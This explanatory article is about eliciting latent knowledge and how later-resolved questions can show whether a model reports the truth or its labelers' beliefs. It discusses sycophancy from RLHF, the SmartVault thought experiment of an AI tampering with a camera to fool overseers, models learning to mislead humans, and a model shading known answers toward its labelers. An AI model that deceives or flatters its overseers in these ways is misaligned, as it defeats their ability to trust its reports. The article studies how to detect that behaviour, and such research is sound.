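# Questions answered only after labeling, as a test of whether a model tracks the truth or its labelers' beliefs

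## Why is it hard to tell whether a model reports the truth or its labelers' beliefs?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully, and much of this training relies on labels, which are judgments that people (labelers) record about a question or a model's answer to it. Developers want the model to learn to give correct answers. But the labels show only what the labelers believed was correct, and a model can do very well in training by learning to predict those beliefs instead.

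A model that reports its labelers' beliefs gives the same answers as one that reports the truth whenever the labelers are right, so nobody would notice the difference. If the labelers are wrong, it repeats their error back to them, even if it has the information to correct them.

### How a model learns from labels

In the simplest arrangement a labeler answers a question with "yes" or "no", and training adjusts the model until its answers match. Chat assistants usually go through a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze in two stages. Labelers first see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to give every response a score, such that the difference between two scores predicts the labelers' choice. In the widely used Bradley–Terry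 version, with scores r₁ and r₂,

P(labelers prefer response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Equal scores predict an even split between two responses, and a two-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring response will be chosen about 88% of the time. The second stage trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses and penalizes it for drifting too far from its starting version.

Neither stage checks answers against the facts. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with verifiable rewards, where a proof checker or a set of software tests scores the answer. A reward model that favors wrong answers may still be a good summary of what the labelers preferred, whereas a checker that favors them was built badly.

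Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The truth-tracking model reports its own best estimate of each answer, and the belief-tracking model reports what its labelers would believe. For simplicity, assume the truth-tracking model knows all the answers. If the labelers are right on all 1,000 questions, both models match every label and earn the same score. If the labelers are right on only 980, the belief-tracking model still matches all 1,000 labels but the truth-tracking model matches 980, so training favors the belief-tracking model. Testing on held-out questions doesn't help either if the same kind of people label those questions.

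### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name and its best-known example. In the example, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence for which people judge the predicted video to be good.

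Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the sequence. Yet the system could hardly have predicted that video correctly without internally representing the tampering that produces it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it represents internally in such cases.

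The natural first attempt is to attach a second output to the system, a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for labelers to be sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the system's own picture of the situation into terms that people use. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The human simulator is a belief-tracking model, and this report uses the two terms interchangeably. Training could produce one even if the model has no wish to please anybody, because imitating human inference may be easier to learn than translating an alien representation of the world.

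The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals that the center received for solving the problem, set the two side by side on a pair of scenes with identical video:

| Camera shows | What happened | Human simulator: still on the pedestal? | Direct translator: still on the pedestal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on pedestal | Thief took it and hacked the camera | Yes | No |

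Easy scenes give training examples like the first row but none like the second. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the labelers never err on these scenes, the two reporters have identical loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and it is unclear which one training would find. If the labelers do err, training favors the human simulator, which copies their errors. Labels that recorded what really happened would help, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even perfect feedback on a model's behavior in training cannot guarantee an honest model.

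### What preference data reward

The SmartVault is a thought experiment, and the nearest thing to it in present-day systems is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. One common explanation is that labelers prefer responses that agree with them, and the model learns this preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three collections of human preferences. For each pair of responses, they asked whether the preferred one was more or less agreeable toward the user's claim, then subtracted the share of "less" from the share of "more". The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers judging as if they had written the requests), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators from five countries). The most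 common result in all three was a tie.

So the pull toward agreement is weaker than usually described, and much of it occurs where the user's claim is valid and agreeing is right. It can still do harm, since on invalid claims about moral and personal matters the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, though it was −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree more generally. These real data have the same ambiguity as the 1,000 questions, because the labels are consistent with both agreeing when a claim is valid and agreeing regardless.

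The choice of reward affects a model's output. In experiments described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), rewarding a model for correctness alone made it correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

### Counterfactual invariance

What separates the two kinds of model is how they would respond if the labelers believed something else. Write B for the labeler's belief, meaning the probability that the labeler gives to "yes", and M for the model's answer, also expressed as a probability of "yes". A model's answer is counterfactually invariant to the labeler's belief if it would stay the same were that belief different and the facts unchanged:

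M(B = b, facts) = M(B = b′, facts), for any two beliefs b and b′.

A pure human simulator's answer, M, always equals the labeler's belief, B. If that belief changes from 0.2 to 0.9, the simulator's answer does too, whatever happened to the diamond, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. This invariance isn't enough to show that a model tracks the truth, since a model that answers "yes" to everything has it too. A truth-tracking model must also change its answer when the facts it knows about change.

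The term "counterfactual invariance" comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should not change its rating when "Mexican food" is replaced with "Indian food". X is the input, Z is the feature that should make no difference, and X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z and all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Here, Z is the labeler's belief instead of the type of food.

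A closely related idea had already appeared in work on fairness, where the feature was a person's race or sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2017 definition by Kusner and colleagues, under which a model is fair if its output would be the same had the person belonged to another group. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and trained a language model to answer both prompts in a pair equally well. They first had to separate out the pairs in which the difference matters to a correct answer, as it can in medicine.

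People's beliefs can also be evidence. If a model reads that nine out of ten geologists expect a volcano to erupt, and it tracks the truth, it should raise its estimate of the chance of an eruption. The "facts" in the equation therefore have to include all the evidence available to the model. Once that evidence is accounted for, the grader's belief must not affect the model's answer.

### Watching beliefs and changing them

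The equation compares what a model does with what it would have done if Z had been different, but a dataset contains only what the model did. Veitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly from observational data, meaning data collected without intervening in the process that produced them. One can, however, check a statistical condition that any invariant predictor must satisfy. In one of the causal structures they consider, the condition is that predictions are independent of Z among cases with the same true label. For questions and labelers, this would mean taking only the questions whose true answer is "yes" and checking whether the model's answers still vary with the labelers' beliefs.

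Invariance requires the trace, but the trace doesn't prove invariance, and which trace to look for depends on what causes what in the data. The check also needs questions on which the labelers' beliefs differ from the truth, and in ordinary labeled data the two usually agree. If labelers are right 98% of the time, only two questions in a hundred distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports its labelers' beliefs, and finding those two takes someone who knows better than the labelers. Research on sycophancy has a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence on why sycophancy grows after RLHF as mostly observational and unable to separate the possible causes.

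The alternative is interventional data, collected after someone deliberately changes what labelers believe. For example, a tester could ask two groups of labelers the same question but show one group a doctored photograph. The facts are the same for both groups, but the photograph makes their beliefs differ. If a model has enough information to tell that the photograph is doctored, but its answer still depends on which group will grade it, the model is tracking the labelers' beliefs.

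Christiano and colleagues consider a similar plan for the SmartVault. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the scene, knowing what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

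Data of this kind take a lot of work to produce. For every question, someone has to invent false evidence good enough to convince people, and someone else has to spend time considering it. The tester must also know the true answer beforehand, so the method can't be used on the questions that people find hardest. Even making clean variations of ordinary text is laborious. Veitch and colleagues, for example, consider it difficult to automate changing a document's sentiment while leaving the rest alone.

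Staging is also a problem because doctored photographs and planted clues may share features that real mistakes lack. A model could learn to answer truthfully on items that look staged and simulate its labelers on all the others. Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own plan, which is that with enough thought, another person could have seen through any trick that one person invents. A reporter could therefore imitate an ideally thorough human, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, and do as well on the staged scenes as the direct translator. It would fail only later, on an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

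### Experiments that nobody arranged

Researchers in medicine and economics often face the same choice between misleading data and experiments that are too costly or intrusive to run. Sometimes they can use a natural experiment instead, a situation in which circumstances, rather than an experimenter, vary one factor nearly independently of another. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions* (2025), a framework for health researchers in Britain, defines natural experiments more narrowly, as events outside researchers' control that divide a population into people who are exposed to something and people who aren't.

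For example, it is hard to learn whether the shingles vaccine protects against dementia by comparing people who took it with people who didn't, because the two groups also differ in motivation and knowledge about health, which medical records barely capture. In Wales, however, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get the vaccine, while those born earlier never could. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that uptake jumped from 0.01% among people born a week too early to 47.2% among those born a week later. People a week apart in age hardly differ in other respects, and their records showed no such jump in earlier diagnoses or in the use of other preventive care. Over seven years, the vaccine lowered the probability of a new dementia diagnosis by 3.5 percentage points. This was a relative reduction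 of about a fifth, with a fairly wide margin of error (6.5% to 33.4%).

The passage of time may offer something comparable for labelers and their beliefs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune's discovery. Astronomers had inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that another planet existed, and had calculated where it should be. But no one had knowingly seen it until late September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. An astronomer who had written down in August how likely the planet was to exist would have recorded a belief about a question that was not settled until September.

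A later-resolved question is one on which people recorded a judgment before the answer became known. The labeling time is when they recorded it, and the outcome, Y, is the answer as it later became known, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Such judgments include forecasts of elections and wars, guesses about unsolved mathematical problems, and confidence in scientific findings that later research overturned. The labelers' mistakes on these questions are real, not staged by a tester, and nobody has to know the true answer beforehand because it eventually becomes known.

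The parallel with the Welsh birthdays is imperfect. Being born a week before or after the cut-off is almost unrelated to a person's health, whereas people's beliefs about an election rest on polls and other evidence that does bear on the result. Beliefs and outcomes will therefore still be correlated to some degree, and will differ only to the extent that the evidence available at labeling time left the question unsettled.

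## Why does an answer that arrives later help to separate belief from truth?

Labelers who forecast an election record their beliefs before there is a result to copy. How far this separates belief from truth depends on what causes what and on how well the labelers used their evidence.

### What causes what

Suppose labelers estimate the probability that a governor will win re-election. The state of the economy and the governor's popularity produce evidence, such as polls and news reports, and the labelers use it to arrive at their belief, B. The same conditions influence how people vote, and therefore the outcome, Y. A scandal that breaks after the labeling time can change the outcome but not the recorded belief. With arrows running from causes to effects, the structure is:

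conditions before labeling → evidence → B

conditions before labeling → Y ← events after labeling

The answer, Y, could not have affected the labelers' beliefs, B, because the labelers finished before anyone knew it. B and Y are connected only through the conditions that influence both.

Ordinary labels usually have a shorter and more reliable connection to the answer. A labeler deciding whether a photograph shows a cat can see the answer in the photograph. Some later-resolved questions have a weaker version of this connection, because the fact already exists at labeling time. For example, a tumor casts a shadow on an X-ray, and a radiologist who sees the shadow gives cancer a higher probability, so the graph needs an arrow from the tumor to the evidence. But the laboratory reports on the tissue only after the radiologist has recorded a judgment, so the tumor can affect that judgment only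 through the X-ray.

The graph would be wrong if beliefs caused outcomes, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. It also describes only the labelers. A model's training data may include later text that reports the outcome, which no labeler could have read.

### Why labelers could not have predicted their surprises

The surprise is the outcome minus the labeler's belief, Y − B. If a labeler gives the governor a 0.7 chance of winning, the surprise is 0.3 after a win and −0.7 after a loss.

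Let I stand for everything the labeler knew at labeling time, and suppose that B is the expected value of Y given I:

B = E[Y | I].

Since Y is either 1 or 0, this expected value is the probability of "yes" given the labeler's information. We can show in three steps that the surprise is uncorrelated with everything the labeler knew.

1. Once I is given, B is a fixed number. The average surprise is therefore E[Y − B | I] = E[Y | I] − B = 0.
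2. Let Z be anything the labeler knew, such as the governor's lead in the polls. Z is also fixed once I is given, so E[Z(Y − B) | I] = Z × E[Y − B | I] = 0.
3. This holds for every state of knowledge the labeler might have been in, so it also holds on average over all of them: E[Z(Y − B)] = 0. The average surprise is zero too, which makes the covariance zero: Cov(Z, Y − B) = E[Z(Y − B)] − E[Z] × E[Y − B] = 0.

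If governors with large poll leads won more often than the labelers expected, the labelers could have improved their forecasts by giving such governors a higher probability of winning. If the labelers had already made full use of the polls, their errors would show no such pattern.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a small example of this. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The surprise (the outcome minus the forecast) will be 1/3 in two cases out of three and −2/3 in the third, which averages to zero. Suppose a second person then sees another flip of the same coin, which also lands heads. Anyone who knows about both flips should say 4/5, or 0 if the second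 flip had been tails. The second flip helps to predict the first forecaster's surprise because that forecaster never saw it.

A model that reports the first forecaster's belief outputs 2/3 however the second flip lands, while a truth-tracking model given both flips outputs 4/5 or 0, depending on the second. If a model's answers correlate with the labelers' surprises, the model must be using something that the labelers did not, which is why the surprises can serve as a test. But a truth-tracking model with only the labelers' information would give the same answers as they did, and the surprises could not distinguish it from a belief-tracking model.

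The derivation assumes a lot about the labelers. A weaker and more familiar assumption is that they are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that a forecast equal to the expected outcome given the forecaster's information is always calibrated. They also prove a converse, that a calibrated forecast makes full use of some information, but that information may be no more than the forecast itself reveals. In their example, a forecaster uses only economic indicators to predict whether a president will be re-elected. This forecaster could be perfectly calibrated, yet the polls they ignored might still predict their surprises. Calibration alone therefore makes surprises uncorrelated with B, but not necessarily with everything else the labeler had available.

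### What stays connected

Because the labeler knows B, the result also applies to B itself: Cov(B, Y − B) = 0. Rearranging this gives

Cov(B, Y) = Var(B),

so calibrated beliefs are correlated with outcomes unless the labelers give every question the same probability. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, derive this equation along with two related facts. The variance of a calibrated forecast can't exceed the variance of the outcome, and it rises as the forecaster learns more. The correlation between B and Y is the standard deviation of B divided by that of Y, so better-informed labelers are harder to tell apart from the truth. If they know everything, B equals Y and there are no surprises left. If they know nothing that distinguishes one question from another, B is constant, and a belief-tracking model has almost nothing to track.

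"Uncorrelated" is also weaker than "independent". The average surprise is zero whatever the labeler believed, but the typical size of the surprise depends on B. Its variance is B(1 − B), which is 0.25 when the labeler says 0.5 and less than 0.01 when the labeler says 0.99. The belief can even be worked out exactly from the surprise. For example, a surprise of −0.7 can only occur when the labeler gave 0.7.

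For the same reason, the zero correlation holds over a whole set of questions but not over a subset chosen by outcome. Among questions whose answer was "yes", the surprise is always 1 − B, so it is perfectly negatively correlated with B.

The link between belief and truth is therefore only partly broken. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts,

Var(Y) = Var(B) + Var(Y − B),

and the first part, which the labelers anticipated, can't help to distinguish the two kinds of model. Only the second part can.

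### A thousand questions

Suppose calibrated labelers give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on 500 questions and 0.3 on another 500. Of the first 500, 350 turn out "yes" and 150 "no", and for the others the numbers are reversed. The outcome matches the side the labelers favored on 700 questions and goes against it on the other 300, which are called surprising items.

The variance of B is 0.04, since every belief is 0.2 away from the average of 0.5. The variance of Y is 0.25. The correlation is therefore 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

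For comparison, take an ordinary dataset of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where the true answer to half of them is "yes" and 97% of the labels are correct. The 97% is realistic, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

| | Later-resolved questions | Ordinary labeled questions |
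|---|---|---|
| Labelers favored "yes", answer was "yes" | 350 | 485 |
| Labelers favored "yes", answer was "no" | 150 | 15 |
| Labelers favored "no", answer was "yes" | 150 | 15 |
| Labelers favored "no", answer was "no" | 350 | 485 |
| Items on which belief and truth differ | 300 | 30 |
| Correlation of belief with truth | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Does the tester know which items differ? | Yes, after they resolve | No |

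A model that knew all the answers would disagree with the labelers on 300 of the later-resolved questions but only 30 of the ordinary ones. (No real model knows all the answers, so the number of useful disagreements will be smaller in both cases.)

The last row of the table matters more than the ratio of ten to one. In balanced sets like these, if labelers favor the right side with frequency p, the correlation is 2p − 1. Calibrated forecasters who gave only probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 would therefore produce the same numbers as in the right-hand column. The tester would still be better off with their forecasts than with ordinary labels, because the tester would eventually learn from the outcomes which 30 were wrong. Finding wrong labels in ordinary data takes separate work. In the study of label errors, an algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowdworkers checked them, but only 51%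 of the flagged labels were wrong.

Even 30 unknown errors can do harm in training, since a human simulator can copy any that are systematic. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. A rate of 3% is 300 times as high as 1 in 10,000, although not all of the errors would be systematic. They mostly suggest ways to remove errors, such as penalizing an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, or training a second AI system to point out where human judgments may be mistaken. With later-resolved questions, a tester instead keeps the errors and uses them to check whether the model tracks the truth or the labelers' beliefs.

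The tester also has to keep the 700 questions on which the labelers favored the right side. In the 300 surprising questions, every question the labelers gave 0.7 has the answer "no" and every question they gave 0.3 has the answer "yes", so a model could get all 300 right by contradicting the labelers, without knowing anything about the world.

### When the labelers are miscalibrated

Real labelers are often overconfident or underconfident, and either can mislead a tester. Suppose they are underconfident, so that the answer turns out to be "yes" for 85% of the questions they give a probability of 0.7 and for 15% of those they give 0.3. The average surprise is then 0.15 in the first group and −0.15 in the second. Surprises are higher where B is higher, so a model that only repeats B will appear to predict them. Overconfident labelers produce the opposite bias.

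The remedy is to replace each belief with the frequency of "yes" among all the questions that received that belief. In symbols, B = b becomes

c(b) = E[Y | B = b],

and the adjusted surprise is Y − c(B). Satopää and colleagues describe the same replacement as a way to calibrate forecasts before combining them. In the example, 0.7 becomes 0.85 and 0.3 becomes 0.15. The adjusted surprise averages zero at every level of belief, so it is uncorrelated with B and with anything computed from B alone. A belief-tracking model still reports 0.7 and 0.3, but it no longer gets credit for doing so.

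Breast imaging shows how this might work with real judgments. Radiologists rate suspicious findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 4A means a 2–10% probability of cancer, 4B means 10–50% and 4C means 50–95%. Later tests show whether the patient had cancer. In *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion Categorized by Age*, a study at Songklanagarind Hospital in Thailand, the observed cancer rates were 4.1%, 29.8% and 76.7%, all within the stated ranges. In *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, where radiologists rated magnetic resonance images, 24 of the 169 findings rated 4A were malignant. That is 14.2%, above the range for 4A.

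If a tester recorded each of those 169 judgments as 0.06, the middle of the 4A range, the average surprise would be about 0.08. Recording them as 0.142 brings the average to zero. That figure is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3% to 20.4%, and a tester can't safely use one from another hospital. *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 18 articles in which the cancer rate for 4A ranged from 2.5% to 18.3%. The tester should take the frequencies from the same labelers and the same sort of question.

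The Thai data also show why calibration may not be enough. Category 4B had an overall cancer rate of 29.8%, but the rate was 51% for women over 60 and about 27% for women between 35 and 60. If every 4B judgment counts as 0.298, the average surprise for the older women is about 0.22, so age predicts the surprise even though it was available when the radiologist made the judgment. The older group had only 37 findings. The scale may also have caused the difference, since a radiologist who privately thought 45% for an older patient and 20% for a younger one would have had to write 4B for both. Either way, a model could predict some of these surprises from age alone. A tester can prevent this by calculating the frequency separately for each age group, if there are enough cases, or by asking labelers for exact probabilities.

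### Unsettled outcomes and unknown ones

When a question is answered only after labeling, its outcome may be unsettled at labeling time, as in an election that hasn't been held yet, or settled but unknown. A mathematical conjecture is already true or false when mathematicians guess at it, a patient already has cancer or doesn't when the radiologist looks at the scan, and Neptune was already in its orbit before Galle found it. An outcome can also go from unsettled to settled but unknown, as an election result does between the close of voting and the end of the count.

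The difference affects how much a surprise can reveal about a model. Let P be the probability that someone would give to "yes" if they knew every relevant fact that existed at labeling time. Then

Y − B = (Y − P) + (P − B).

The first term depends on later events, so nobody could have known it, while the second is what the labelers missed. Suppose labelers give the favorites in many elections a 0.7 chance of winning, and that full knowledge of the facts would have put half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The surprises have a variance of 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from later events and 0.04 from what the labelers missed. Even a fully informed, honest model could therefore predict less than a fifth of the variance. If the outcome is already settled when the labelers answer, P equals Y and the first term is zero, so the whole surprise comes from something that was already true.

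Settled but unknown outcomes are therefore closer to the alignment problem than unsettled ones. In the SmartVault, too, the answer is already a fact, and the model may represent it internally although its overseers can't see it. Similarly, a model might detect a pattern in a scan that radiologists miss. But when an election result depends on next week's news, a model can at most estimate the probability better than the labelers do, and a forecast that turns out wrong may still have been its honest best estimate. The advantage of unsettled outcomes is that nothing written before the event can contain the answer.

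The derivation needs some care when applied to mathematical questions. Mathematicians who guess at a conjecture already have the axioms from which its truth or falsity may follow, so on a strict reading they have all the information they need and B should be 0 or 1. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar allow for something like this by defining a forecaster's information as what the forecaster actually uses, which may be less than what is available. For mathematicians, the information I has to be what they have worked out so far. The derivation doesn't guarantee that their guesses are calibrated, so that has to be checked against the record.

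### Surprises in economics

Economists have long used recorded expectations in a similar way. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Investors anticipate many changes to this target, so bond prices often adjust before the announcement. *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates* (Kuttner, 2000) separates the expected part of each change from the surprise, using the prices of futures contracts that pay out according to the overnight rate. On 29 September 1998, the Federal Reserve cut its target by 0.25 percentage points, as investors had expected, so the surprise was zero. On 15 October it made another cut of the same size, but investors had expected almost no change, and the surprise was −0.26 percentage points.

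Kuttner separated the expected and surprise parts of 42 changes in the Federal Reserve's target rate between 1989 and 2000. When he related interest rates to the whole change, the yield on 12-month Treasury bills appeared to rise 0.22 percentage points for each point of increase in the target. When he used the two parts separately, the yield rose 0.73 points for each point of surprise and did not respond to the expected part. The first figure had blended these two relationships, much as a model's accuracy on ordinary labeled data blends agreement with the labelers and agreement with the truth.

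Futures prices, like labels, are imperfect records of belief, because they may include a premium that investors demand for taking on risk. Kuttner therefore measured the surprise by the one-day change in the futures price, which cancels out any premium that stays the same from one day to the next.

The two fields use surprises differently. Bond yields respond to a surprise because investors hear the announcement, but a model that answers without access to the outcome can't be responding to it. If its answers are correlated with surprises, the reason must be evidence that already existed and that the labelers missed or misread.

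Economists have also tested the assumption behind the derivation. Under the hypothesis of rational expectations, people use all the information available to them, so nothing they knew at the time should predict their errors. Kuttner cites his earlier work with Krueger, which found no significant correlation between the errors of forecasts based on futures prices and other variables known when the contracts were priced. Later studies reached a different conclusion. Bauer and Swanson (2022), in *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification*, report that the surprises were correlated with economic and financial data published before the announcements, and that in their previous work such data accounted for 10–40% of the variance in the surprises.

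Investors with money at stake would presumably have exploited this pattern if they had noticed it. Bauer and Swanson argue that they couldn't have, because the Federal Reserve had become more responsive to economic news over the years and investors were still learning how responsive it was. On this account, the errors could be predicted only by looking back over the whole period. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026), in *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn’t Speak*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They found the same kind of predictability in interest-rate movements around the time inflation and employment figures are published, when investors learn nothing directly about the Federal Reserve's behavior. They found no systematic predictability at randomly chosen times on the same days.

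Bauer and Swanson's correction doesn't depend on who is right about the cause. They use the earlier data to predict each surprise and keep only the part that the data don't predict. This made little difference to the estimated effects on financial markets, but those on the wider economy became up to four times as large. A tester could do the same with labelers' surprises by checking whether anything on record at labeling time predicts them and subtracting the predicted part. For the 4B findings in Thailand, that would mean subtracting the part of the surprise that the patient's age predicts.

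## How would the test be run on a model?

Suppose a tester has the labelers' beliefs and the outcomes for a set of questions resolved after labeling. The tester could train a model on the beliefs and measure how well it predicts the outcomes, or take a finished model and estimate how closely its answers follow the beliefs and how closely they follow the outcomes. The tester could also train copies of a model on different people's beliefs, or look inside a model for a representation of the truth. All four procedures assume that the model hasn't read the outcomes. The examples below use the same thousand questions as before. Calibrated labelers gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half, and 300 outcomes went against the side they favored.

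### Training on beliefs and scoring on outcomes

The most direct way to run the test is to repeat the kind of training that causes the problem, using questions where the tester can later find out who was right.

1. Divide the later-resolved questions into a training set and a test set, keeping questions about the same event together.
2. Train the model to predict the labelers' beliefs on the training set, without showing it any outcomes.
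3. Ask the model for a probability of "yes" on each question in the test set.
4. Score these probabilities against the outcomes, and do the same for the labelers' beliefs.

A common choice for step 4 is the Brier score, (M − Y)², the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call this property critically important because it encourages honest forecasting.

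On the thousand questions, a belief-tracking model would score 0.09 on each of the 700 where the labelers favored the right side and 0.49 on each of the other 300, for an average of 0.21, the same as the labelers. A truth-tracking model that knew every answer would score 0. The training in step 2 pushes the model toward copying the labelers, so if it still predicts the outcomes better than they did, it must be using something they lacked or ignored.

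A model trained on many people's labels may learn their average belief, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's because individual errors partly cancel. Such a model could beat most of its labelers and still be tracking their beliefs, so the test should require a model to score higher than the average belief.

A score equal to or below the labelers' doesn't show whether the model is tracking the truth or copying their beliefs. A model that copies them could match their score, or score lower if it copies badly. A model that tracks the truth could also match their score if it has no more information than they do, or score lower if it lacks some of their evidence.

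The tester also has to rule out luck. Lerch and colleagues describe a standard method, the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average per-question difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the two were equally good. Questions that depend on the same events aren't independent evidence, so the standard error has to allow for the correlation between them.

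### Separating two influences on a finished model

Training a new model reveals something about a method of training, but a tester may want to examine a model that people already use. In that case the tester asks the model for its probabilities, M, and fits the equation

M = a + bB + cY

by choosing the values of a, b and c that make the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient b shows how much the model's answers rise with the labelers' belief among questions with the same outcome. The coefficient c shows how much higher its answers are on questions that turned out "yes" than on questions that received the same belief but turned out "no".

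The model shouldn't receive B when it answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting program that can provide or withhold this input, which is the crowd's estimate (a market price or a community forecast). On questions taken from prediction markets, the estimate is the most powerful single input. An honest model would follow it for good reason, which would raise b. The tester should also remove the estimate from any news articles supplied as evidence.

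A pure belief-tracking model has M = B, so b = 1 and c = 0. A truth-tracking model that knows every answer has M = Y, so b = 0 and c = 1. Real models will usually know only some answers. Suppose an honest model has all the labelers' evidence and one extra signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever side the labelers favor.

When the labelers' evidence gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the odds of "yes" are 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the model multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if the signal points to "yes" and divides them by 4 if it points to "no".

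- If the signal points to "yes", the odds become 28 to 3, a probability of 28/31 = 0.903.
- If it points to "no", they become 7 to 12, a probability of 7/19 = 0.368.

When the labelers' evidence gives 0.3, the same calculation produces 12/19 = 0.632 and 3/31 = 0.097.

The signal is right four times out of five. On questions with a belief of 0.7 that turn out "yes", the model's average answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. The other three averages follow in the same way:

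| | Outcome "yes" | Outcome "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers gave 0.7 | 0.796 | 0.475 |
| Labelers gave 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.204 |

Moving from "no" to "yes" raises the average answer by 0.32 in both rows, so c ≈ 0.32. Moving from a belief of 0.3 to 0.7 raises it by about 0.27 in both columns, and dividing that by the 0.4 change in belief gives b ≈ 0.68.

The two coefficients add up to 1, as they must for any honest, calibrated model that has all the labelers' evidence. Among questions that the labelers gave 0.7, such a model's answers average 0.7, because its extra information raises some and lowers others by amounts that cancel. For these models, c is also the share of the variance in the surprises that the model predicted, here 0.067 out of 0.21. So c must be below 1 when outcomes are unsettled at labeling time. In the earlier election example, where later events accounted for 0.17 of a variance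 of 0.21, even a model that had every relevant fact at labeling time would have c = 0.19 and b = 0.81.

Miscalibrated labelers distort this test less than they would a simple correlation between answers and surprises. A model that repeats B still gives b = 1 and c = 0, because B is in the equation. A model that distorts the labelers' beliefs, for example by pushing them toward 0 and 1, could produce a misleading c if the labelers were miscalibrated. The tester can prevent this by replacing a + bB with a separate constant for each level of belief, so that c depends only on comparisons between questions to which the labelers gave the same probability.

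The test also depends on the model answering with probabilities. Suppose the honest model with the extra signal had to answer "yes" or "no", which we record as 1 or 0. It would answer "yes" when its probability was 0.903 or 0.632 and "no" in the other two cases, so its answer would always match the signal. The coefficients would then be b = 0 and c = 0.6, even though the model knows the same things as before.

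### Honest models that look dishonest, and the reverse

Different models can produce the same coefficients:

| Model | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the labelers' beliefs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, with only the labelers' evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, with the labelers' evidence and the signal | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Knows every answer but shades it toward the labelers | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
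| Honest, with only the signal | 0.32 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Honest, knows every answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An honest model with only the labelers' evidence gives the same answers as they do, so the first two rows are identical and a high b is not evidence of dishonesty. A c clearly above zero shows that the model isn't just repeating the recorded beliefs.

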